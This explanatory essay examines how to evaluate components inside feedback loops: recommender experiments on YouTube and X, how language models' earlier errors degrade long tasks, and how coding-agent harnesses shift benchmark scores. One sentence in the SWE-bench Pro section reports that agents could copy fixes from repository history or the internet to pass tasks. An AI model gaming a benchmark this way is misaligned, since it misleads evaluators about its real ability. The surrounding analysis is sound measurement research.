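Whether the recommender is "moderating" also depends on what it is compared with. If YouTube recommended videos at random, the average score would be near zero, and the most extreme users would show the largest gap. For the same reason, a recommender that predicts a user's taste imperfectly will tend to look moderate compared with that user. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether YouTube's recommender leads to less extreme viewing than search, subscriptions or a chronological list would.

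Finally, the result covers only one platform and period. The bots ran in early 2023, and YouTube says changes it made in 2019 cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their findings to the years since those changes because nobody outside the company can recreate the older system. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They think this made little difference but cannot rule out an effect.

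Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the common claim that passively following YouTube's recommendations for 60 videos leads people to more extreme content than they would otherwise have watched. Neither panels nor ordinary audits could have tested that claim.

### Changing the recommendations for real users

Other researchers let people make their own choices and changed the data available to the recommender. *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent users. For two weeks, a browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab for some participants, which changed the history available to YouTube without showing the participants anything. Others saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group got neither.

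The hidden videos increased how much news YouTube recommended and how much people chose to watch, and the increase continued after the treatment ended. The banner had no observable effect. Yu and colleagues found that recommendations influenced later viewing more than viewing influenced later recommendations.

This result is compatible with the bots result, though the two look like opposites. Yu and colleagues studied how much news people watch, and a recommender could strongly influence that without making anyone's politics more extreme. The comparison between the two treatments is also uneven, because a banner is a weak way to change what someone wants. We can therefore learn little from its failure about how much preferences matter.

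The changes in viewing did not affect participants' political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found limited effects in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers controlled the recommendations on a custom-built video site, but participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. That is too short to test whether effects build up over months or years.

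### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. At the time, X offered a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a user followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added posts from other accounts. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, the default. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Random assignment, like the randomly withheld predictions in a hospital, created variation that did not come from the users themselves.

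The design contains two experiments. One measures the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed. The other, an ablation, measures the effect of turning the algorithm off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed.

| Share of participants who | Chronological throughout | Turned on | Algorithmic throughout | Turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
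| call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on produced statistically significant changes in all four outcomes, while turning it off produced none. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Turning it off moved them 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction. The reported p-value for that second estimate implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, so the study had enough data to detect a reversal as large as the original effect.

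Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own side.

### When the loop stores a component's effects

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the follow list explains the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed showed people posts from conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so these people still see the activists' posts after they leave the algorithmic feed.

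The researchers checked this by comparing chronological feeds, using a browser extension that 599 participants ran at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (95% interval: 2.6 to 15.5) in the chronological feeds of people whom the researchers had moved to the algorithm than in those of people who had never left the chronological setting. The same chronological rule produced both sets of feeds, so the difference came from whom people followed.

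A simple model shows how this affects an ablation. Let c be the share of conservative posts in a user's original chronological feed, a the share the algorithm adds directly while it is on, and f the share from accounts the user followed because of the algorithm.

| State of the loop | Conservative share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Algorithm never on | c |
| Algorithm on for some time | c + a + f |
| Algorithm turned off again | c + f |

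Turning the algorithm on adds a + f, but turning it off removes only a. When Gauthier and colleagues compared the two feeds of the same users, the share of conservative posts was 2.9 points higher in the algorithmic feed. With a = 2.9 and f = 9.0, turning the algorithm on would add 11.9 points and turning it off would remove 2.9, about a quarter as much. These figures are rough because they come from different groups of participants and the two effects may not be additive. But the reasoning holds for any loop with a store of this kind. An ablation measures what a component contributes now, given the changes it has already made to the system, and that contribution can be close to zero even when those changes are large.

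To learn how the system would look if the component had never been there, an evaluator has to start before the loop has stored any of the component's effects, or erase them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could reset their bots by deleting the accounts' watch histories, but nobody can reset a person that way. Swapping the model inside a coding agent halfway through a task has the same problem, because the old model's errors remain in the history.

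Stored effects would also help to explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 American election. AlgorithmWatch, in its *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study*, doubted that three months without the algorithm would reveal its effects. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a study in which people stopped using Facebook did reduce polarisation. Quitting removes the accounts a person follows as well as the algorithm, so this result fits their explanation, but quitting also removes much else.

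### How far the X result goes

The main weakness is that different people took part in the two halves of the experiment. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were on average slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not change the results. But people who turn an algorithm off may differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as a desire for control, and may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as does Belén Laspra, an outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). A cleaner test would turn the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed and later turn it off for a random half of them.

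The follow list may also be only part of what makes the algorithm's effect last. Seven weeks of posts can change someone's opinion of the war in Ukraine, and the new opinion may last even after the posts stop. The experiment shows that the algorithm changed both follows and opinions, but it doesn't show that the follows kept the opinions in place. To test that, researchers would have to restore some participants' old follow lists.

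The direction of the effect is even less likely to generalise. Walter Quattrociocchi, another of the experts, attributes it to a system that promotes whatever gets the most engagement, which in that setting happened to be conservative content. Other platforms or countries could produce a different slant. X has also kept changing its algorithm since 2023.

In November 2024, Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by a language model with one of 14 fixed personas (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). The algorithmic feed again contained more right-leaning posts than the chronological one, as well as more toxic and polarising posts. However, the accounts could follow authors they came across, so the algorithm may have influenced whom they followed and therefore some of what appeared in their chronological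 feeds.

The fixed personas are more useful for measuring how a platform responds to a user's displayed age, gender or location. Real users of different ages also behave differently, so comparing them mixes the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour. Morosini and colleagues gave the same persona to accounts that displayed different ages, genders or locations. On average these signals had little effect on the content shown, but the average hid differences in their effects between personas.

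Researchers can also build the recommender themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 politically affiliated users of Bluesky, a social network with an open design, to one of three custom feeds. Diversifying the feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. In this design, the researchers know exactly which component they are testing and can be sure it doesn't change during the study. But they are measuring the effects of their own feeds, and a feed built to resemble X's may differ from it in important ways.

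Simulation can also separate a recommender from its users. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) uses a model fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. Some of the model's parameters describe what users see, and others describe how they respond. In all but one month, the model predicted retweets better than repeating the previous month's retweets did. When the researchers replaced the simulated recommender with a chronological feed, the simulated users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more.

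The data contain retweets but not views, so the split between recommender and user depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes, for example, that people never retweet an account they did not retweet the month before. The simulated recommender therefore cannot lead anyone to start retweeting a new account, which is the kind of change that Gauthier and colleagues believe made the effects of X's algorithm last.

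## Long tasks: a language model that reads its own earlier errors

An agent that completes half of its 69-step tasks appears to get each step right about 99% of the time. The inference assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes t steps with probability p^t, and it succeeds half the time at a length of

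H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

This formula gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes. The paper treats the assumptions as simplifications, and its experiments show how far a language model can depart from them.

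### A running total

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user named one word. The model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The prompt supplied both the facts and the plan, so every mistake was in carrying out the plan.

Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, got the first turn right almost every time without writing out any reasoning, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 turns. If its accuracy per turn, p, were constant, it could be at most 0.5^(1/15), or about 95.5%, which is too low to match the near-perfect first turn.

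One reason is that the first turn is easier, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. In separate tests, models were nearly perfect at lookup alone and at adding two numbers, but their accuracy slowly declined when they had to maintain a total. Earlier errors can't explain why so few runs stayed error-free, because a model has no errors of its own to read until it makes the first one.

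To see what happens after that, Sinha and colleagues measured *turn accuracy*, the share of turns on which the model correctly updates its previous total, whether or not that total was right. If the model has reported 57 instead of 60 and the next number is −5, the correct update is 52. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, perhaps because the growing history became harder to process, or perhaps because reading their own earlier errors made the models more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect *self-conditioning*.

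### Error-free and error-injected histories

In an ordinary run, the history gets longer and collects more errors at the same time. Sinha and colleagues separated length from errors by writing the model's earlier answers themselves and choosing what share were wrong. The imaginary experimenter used the same method to tell component A from component C.

With an error-free history, the model reads 99 correct answers before turn 100. If it is less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, the drop comes from the longer history, along with somewhat harder sums, since the total has usually reached the hundreds by then. Injecting errors changes the share of wrong answers in the history but not the number of turns, so the errors cause any further drop on turn 100.

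Both effects appeared. Larger models handled long tasks better, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But even these became steadily less accurate as the share of injected errors rose. Testing only with error-free histories would not have revealed this weakness.

Under this scoring, a model that corrected the earlier mistakes and reported the true total would lose the point, because it would not have updated the wrong total it was shown. This probably matters little here, since even the large models failed to add more than about six numbers in one turn without reasoning.

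Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training. A language model learns to produce likely continuations, and a transcript full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Reasoning and shorter histories

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to seek the right answer instead of continuing the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns, as the harness does, may help. The models' reasoning did not refer to their previous answers, so they presumably added up the numbers again from the list of words. Recomputing the sum works only if the original inputs are still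 available and undamaged.

Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. That test is harder to interpret because the experimenters had to invent both the reasoning and the answers in the history. Leaving correct reasoning next to a wrong answer would have tested how the model handles a contradiction.

Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and a smaller window worked better. But a smaller window both removes old errors and shortens the history, so this result can't show which change mattered. It also depends on a task in which the last total contains everything the model needs. *LEAD* (2026) finds that splitting puzzles into isolated steps does more than cutting the context to make long execution reliable.

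### What newer experiments find

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. Newer work suggests reasoning protects models less than the Qwen3 result implied. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution and told them to check it before solving the problem. The table shows the share of correct answers on 13 competition problems from 2025, with 16 attempts at each.

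| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

Qwen3-32B lost more than 20 points here, although reasoning had protected models in its family in the running-total task. This is probably because the draft addressed the same problem and the prompt included an instruction to read it, so the model could not simply ignore it. Labelling the draft as wrong did not restore the lost accuracy. The stronger models lost much less, and on a similar set from 2024 one wrong draft barely affected GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

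An earlier error can also make later answers wrong without causing any new errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number each record in a long series. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of its answers, and in all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number, so every later count was wrong. Turn accuracy would have shown no problem, because each later update was correct. With a reminder of the true count before each message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

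The same model also had to flag records it had seen before. Its error rate on this job rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards, but it missed repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often after step 200 than before. The additional errors were false alarms and missed repeats from 150 or 300 steps earlier, most of which could occur only late in a run. An error rate that rises during a task may therefore reflect harder inputs, even if the model's response to any given input hasn't changed.

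A single error also does not always ruin the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted an error into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 28% of cases. The model corrected the error in 27%, and in 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. These shares depend on the rules used to classify the responses, and a simpler set of rules put the share of wrong answers at 43%.

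Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a procedure in which almost any error ruins the result. GPT-OSS-120B had to compute MD5, a standard method of turning text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier ones. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 were correct, which implies 99.75% accuracy per call under the p^t model. Another 71 runs produced no code. Counting them as failures lowers the implied accuracy to 99.2%, although some of those 71 were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

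Seven of the long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure, and none of the successful runs did, so the failures were not independent. The success rate also fell sharply when the harness removed the model's own reasoning from its history. In the running-total task, however, deleting old reasoning may have protected the models, so no single rule about what to keep in the history suits every task.

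Long tasks remain difficult for newer systems. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of tasks falls at 13 steps to about a fifth of its score on short tasks. This decline alone is not evidence of self-conditioning, because a constant error rate per step would also make longer tasks fail more often.

### Injected errors and real ones

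Component C's errors came from hard steps. Choosing where to inject errors rules out that explanation, but the injected errors may not resemble the ones a model would make.

Inserted errors may not need to closely resemble a model's own to have some effect. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into models' earlier turns. For coding and mathematics, they usually used the model's own most common mistake, and performance fell by about 40% in tests of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For multiple-choice questions, which they gave to smaller models, they picked a wrong option at random, and performance also fell. In both cases, though, the model was answering the same question again, so it could err by repeating the old answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) is closer to the running-total design, and finds that a model's earlier yes-or-no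 answer shifts its answer to a different question.

The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. *DataTrace* (2026) compares how well agents found the causes of faults that researchers planted in data pipelines and of ten real incidents. No family of fault appeared in both sets. GPT-5 succeeded in 43% of the planted cases and 70% of the real ones, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 11% and 10%. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, but the planted faults would have given a poor estimate of GPT-5's success rate on real incidents.

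Whether a model corrects an error also depends on who appears to have made it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that moved wrong claims, unchanged, from a model's own reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An injected error should therefore appear in the same place as the natural error it stands for.

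Evidence that self-conditioning matters in realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyzes 95 failed runs, in which the original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the history contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

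Both analyses behind these figures cover only failed runs. They leave out agents that made an early error and recovered, so we can't tell from them how often an early error leads to failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also argue that a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They recommend continuing the same agent from a saved point with a different history, provided the saved point reproduces the original run accurately.

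### When the errors are in the files

In the running-total task, an error exists only in the conversation. A coding agent's errors also change the repository, and starting a new conversation doesn't undo them. Correcting only the conversation history wouldn't be enough either, because the agent would then read about successful edits while working on damaged files, a combination no real run would produce.

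*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how inherited files affect an agent's ability to fix bugs, using 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains of related bugs. In one condition, the agent started each bug in a corrected repository that contained the reference fixes for all earlier bugs in the chain. In another, it inherited the repository its own fixes had produced but began a new conversation. Across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs in corrected repositories and 36.5% in inherited ones. The rate fell in all 21 combinations of model and method.

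Averaging the results for the 97 chains of three bugs over the seven models shows where the loss occurs.

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected repository | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Inherited repository | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Inherited repository and conversation | 55% | 35% | 23% |

The conditions are equivalent for the first bug, and their results agree, as expected. Agents fixed more of the later bugs when the earlier code was correct, so the later bugs are not harder in themselves.

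The p^t model fails here. If success on each bug were independent, agents with inherited repositories would fix all three bugs in about 4% of chains (0.56 × 0.35 × 0.22), but they did so in 17%. Since at most 35% of chains had successes on both earlier bugs, agents fixed the third bug at least 49% of the time after two successes and at most 8% of the time after any earlier failure. With corrected repositories, independence would give about 23% and agents completed 20%, so the successes did not cluster. Both conditions used the same chains, so differences in difficulty between chains can't explain the clustering with inherited repositories.

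Like component A, these agents do worse after an error, but the cause may be the task rather than the model's response to the error. If an earlier fix left out a change that the next bug's tests rely on, a good programmer might also fail, because the new bug report doesn't mention the missing work. Jin and colleagues found that omissions were about nine times as common as excessive edits among the later failures they could trace to one shared file. They also acknowledge that some tests check for details that no bug report mentioned, so an agent can do everything it was asked and still fail later.

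Other features of the design may enlarge the gap. The corrected repositories included the reference tests for earlier bugs as well as the fixes, and these may have served as worked examples. Jin and colleagues also chose bugs that affect overlapping code, and kept only chains in which another model had fixed most of the bugs from corrected repositories. These choices help isolate the effect of inherited code, but the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sequence of bugs.

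Jin and colleagues examined one of the three methods of managing context in more detail. They attribute 48% of the later failures to the inherited repository, because the same model fixed those bugs when it started from a corrected repository. That share is probably too high, since agents' results vary between runs and the model would, by chance, fix some bugs in one run but not the other. Counting the bugs it fixed only when it started from the inherited repository would give some idea of how many.

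Keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average, at 36.9% against 36.5%. Reading old mistakes may have done little harm, or useful information in the conversation may have made up for the harm. GPT-5.5 was the exception, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%.

### Failure rates from success curves

Researchers have also tried to infer a constant failure rate from an agent's success on tasks of different lengths. The best-known data come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve to each agent's success rate against that time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human expert would need for the task. An agent with a half-life of one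 hour would then complete half of its one-hour tasks and a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher reanalysed the data with a formula that lets the failure rate change:

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k),

where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With h set to one hour, the formula gives these results.

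| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

The last row shows how much an extrapolation to high reliability depends on the choice of curve. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the new formula and predicts a 99% length about 20 times as long, and concludes that these lengths are deeply uncertain.

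The failure rate can also fall over time without the agent becoming more reliable. If two kinds of task are equally common, and the agent fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour on one and 2 per hour on the other, the average rate starts at 1.05 per hour. After two hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on the easier kind, so the average rate among them is 0.14 per hour. Heckman faced the same problem with employment histories.

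The behaviour of a single step is even harder to infer from METR's curves. They record only whether each run succeeded, not when the agent went wrong, and longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. Self-conditioning could make errors more frequent within each run while differences between tasks make the overall failure rate appear to fall. To separate these effects, an evaluator would need to run the same task repeatedly and record when each error occurred and whether the agent recovered.

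## Coding agents: separating the model from the software around it

Benchmark tables often credit a coding agent's score to its language model alone, although the harness, the software around the model, also affects the score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's work into six jobs: collecting observations, building the context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, storing state and checking results.

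All six can affect a single step of a bug fix. Before the model writes anything, the harness chooses which tools to describe and how much of the history to include, and it may replace old steps with a summary. If a command fails, the harness may retry it, pass on the raw error message or explain the error in a standard format. When the model submits a fix, the harness may accept it at once, or run the tests first and send the model back to work.

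In the earlier formula for R, the harness therefore helps determine the inputs d(x) the model receives. It also affects how much an output is worth, because a badly formatted command may end one agent's run but only make another agent retry.

### One model, several scores

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of bug fixes and new features in real codebases.

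The lower figure comes from the benchmark's developer, Scale Labs, whose *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard gives the model 45.89% (±3.6 points at 95% confidence) in a harness called SWE-agent. The higher figure is harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells a search tool for coding agents. A chart by Quesma (2026) marks the figure as self-reported.

Other first-hand results are lower than 55.4%. Anthropic reported averages over five trials, but its table does not name the harness. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, compared three harnesses for Augment Code on the 731 public tasks. Augment Code sells one of the harnesses, Auggie. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), used Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no special tools.

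| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi |
| Not named | 51.6% with extended thinking, 52.0% without | Anthropic |

These results support a harness effect of about 6 points rather than 9.5. The two figures for Claude Code also differ by almost 6 points, so naming the harness isn't enough to specify the test. Versions, time limits and model settings can also affect the score.

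Larger effects exist. *Position* lists nine harnesses that ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with scores from 58.0% for Claude Code to 79.8% for ForgeCode. But teams that submit to a leaderboard have a reason to tune their harnesses for it, so this range probably exaggerates what an ordinary change of harness would do. (None of these models is current. Morph lists a developer-reported 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro for the newer Claude Opus 5.5.)

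### Model, harness and interaction

CAIS also ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in both Terminus-2 and Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain from Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

The full model beats nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex. Codex may mask the smaller model's mistakes, as the recovery system did in the network-traffic agent. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained its small models on Codex's conventions. These scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

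When every model runs in every harness, an evaluator can split each score into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction.

For the full model and nano, the overall average is 48.7%. The full model averages 3.9 points above that, and Terminus-2 averages 4.7 points below. These two effects alone would give the full model 47.9% in Terminus-2. Its actual score is 50.5%, so the interaction is +2.6 points.

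The variance of the scores splits in the same way:

total variance = variance of model effects + variance of harness effects + variance of interactions.

This gives 44.6 = 15.4 + 22.3 + 6.9, in squared percentage points. The split is exact, but it describes only the models and harnesses in the table. If the only models were GPT-5.4 mini and nano, which score about the same on average, the model variance would be close to zero.

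### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often affects scores more than the model does. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 bug fixes in Python projects. Each model worked in three harnesses:

- The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool.
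- The improved harness summarised older steps, retrieved relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried temporary failures.
- The full harness added self-checks at every step, detection of repeated actions, and a way to return to an earlier state.

All agents had a limit of 50 steps. The researchers ran each combination twice on the same tasks. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, with the result of each run in brackets.

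| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Variance across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 (52, 53) | 56.5 (57, 56) | 65.5 (66, 65) | 29.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 (55, 55) | 58.5 (59, 58) | 63.5 (64, 63) | 12.17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 (52, 52) | 59.0 (59, 59) | 60.5 (61, 60) | 13.72 |
| Variance across models | 1.72 | 1.17 | 4.22 | |

The average variance is 18.48 across harnesses and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8. Both averages include the interaction between model and harness, which we can separate out using the nine scores. The variance is 0.56 for the model effects, 16.67 for the harness effects and 1.81 for the interaction. So about three quarters of the 2.37 comes from models responding differently to the harnesses, and the rest comes from some models being better than others overall.

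The harness effect looks real. In both runs, all three models improved with each of the two harness upgrades, and the average gain from the minimal to the full harness was 10 points. In the logs, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier information or broke other tests. The full harness caught failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its work. These differences may explain the gain, but each upgrade changed several features at once, so the grid can't show which of them helped.

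### The six reversals

Zhang and colleagues also report that changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine possible comparisons. The table shows which model led in each harness and by how many points.

| Models compared | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 | GPT by 2.5 | GPT by 2.0 | GLM by 2.0 |
| GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 | GLM by 0.5 | Kimi by 2.5 | GLM by 5.0 |
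| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 | GPT by 3.0 | Kimi by 0.5 | GPT by 3.0 |

Each row contains two reversals, the most it can, because if the lead changes between two harnesses, the third must agree with one of them. Six is therefore the maximum for the whole grid, but it's weaker evidence than it sounds, because ordering the models at random in each harness would produce all six reversals about 47% of the time (17 in 36).

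Three of the six reversals depend on a half-point lead, which amounts to one more success in 200 attempts. All six occurred in the second run, but in the first run both of these half-point leads were ties, and only three reversals occurred. Those three were the two between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and the one between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 when the full harness replaces the improved one.

Even these three may not hold on other tasks. A score near this level would have a standard error of about 3.5 points if it came from 200 independent attempts. The second run repeated the same 100 tasks, so the error for new tasks could be as large as 5 points. Eight of the nine gaps between models are 3 points or less. Comparing models on the same tasks cancels some of the error, but perhaps not enough for gaps this small. If each of two models solved eight tasks that the other failed, the standard error of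 the gap between them would be about 4 points.

The two runs never differ by more than one task, which is surprisingly little for language models at their default settings. Chance variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the reversals, but the choice of tasks still could. Independent errors of 2 points in each of the nine scores would, on average, produce an interaction variance of 1.8 and a model variance of 0.9. The observed variances are 1.81 and 0.56, so the grid provides little evidence of a model effect or an interaction beyond these 100 tasks. Errors of that size would account for only about 0.9 of the harness variance of 16.67.

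Two larger leaderboards provide better evidence that the harness can change how models rank. Both use the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and each used a single harness for these two models.

| | Terminus-2 (CAIS) | mini-swe-agent (Scale Labs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 51.9% |

Claude leads by 6.2 points on one and GPT by 7.2 on the other, and both gaps are probably too large to be sampling error. But the harness may not be the only difference. CAIS found that agents could copy fixes from a repository's history or the internet, and it tried to block both. According to Morph, Scale has not published which version of mini-swe-agent it used for each result, so some runs may have allowed this copying.

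### Why other comparisons favour the model

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were nearly equal (44.6, 45.3 and 45.4), and they designed the harnesses to provide anywhere from very little support to a great deal. These choices suit their claim, which covers only models of similar ability, but they also largely determine the ratio of 7.8. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the average variance across models would have been 103.9 instead of 2.37, while the variance across harnesses would have stayed at 18.48. The model would then have appeared to matter more than five times as much as the harness.

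Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio isn't universal and that the harness variance depends on which harnesses an evaluator samples. They also point out that "comparable" models are hard to define, since the leaderboard they used to match the models depends on harnesses too.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists seven models that all ran in the same harness, SWE-agent, with a limit of 250 turns. Their scores range from 43.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 16.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, so changing only the model can move the score by more than 27 points. But the top three, all Claude models, are within 4.3 points of one another. An evaluator who compared only those three could easily find that changing the harness affects the score more than changing the model.

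The harness effect also shrinks when all the harnesses are good. Augment Code's *Auggie beats Claude Code on cost and quality* repeats the earlier comparison on SWE-bench Pro with the newer Claude Opus 4.7. The score rose from 49.8% to 59.9% in Claude Code and from 51.8% to 61.8% in Auggie. The newer model therefore added about 10 points in either harness, while the choice of harness made a difference of about 2 points with either model. (The company tested its own product and ran the comparisons at different times, so the harnesses may have changed as well.)

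Morph describes a similar result from a team at imec, a research institute. The team tested two open models in three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Each of the six combinations solved between 28 and 33 of 64 tasks, a range small enough to be due to chance. But GLM-5.3-Flash cost about twice as much to run in Claude Code as in Codex, so harnesses with similar success rates can differ greatly in efficiency.

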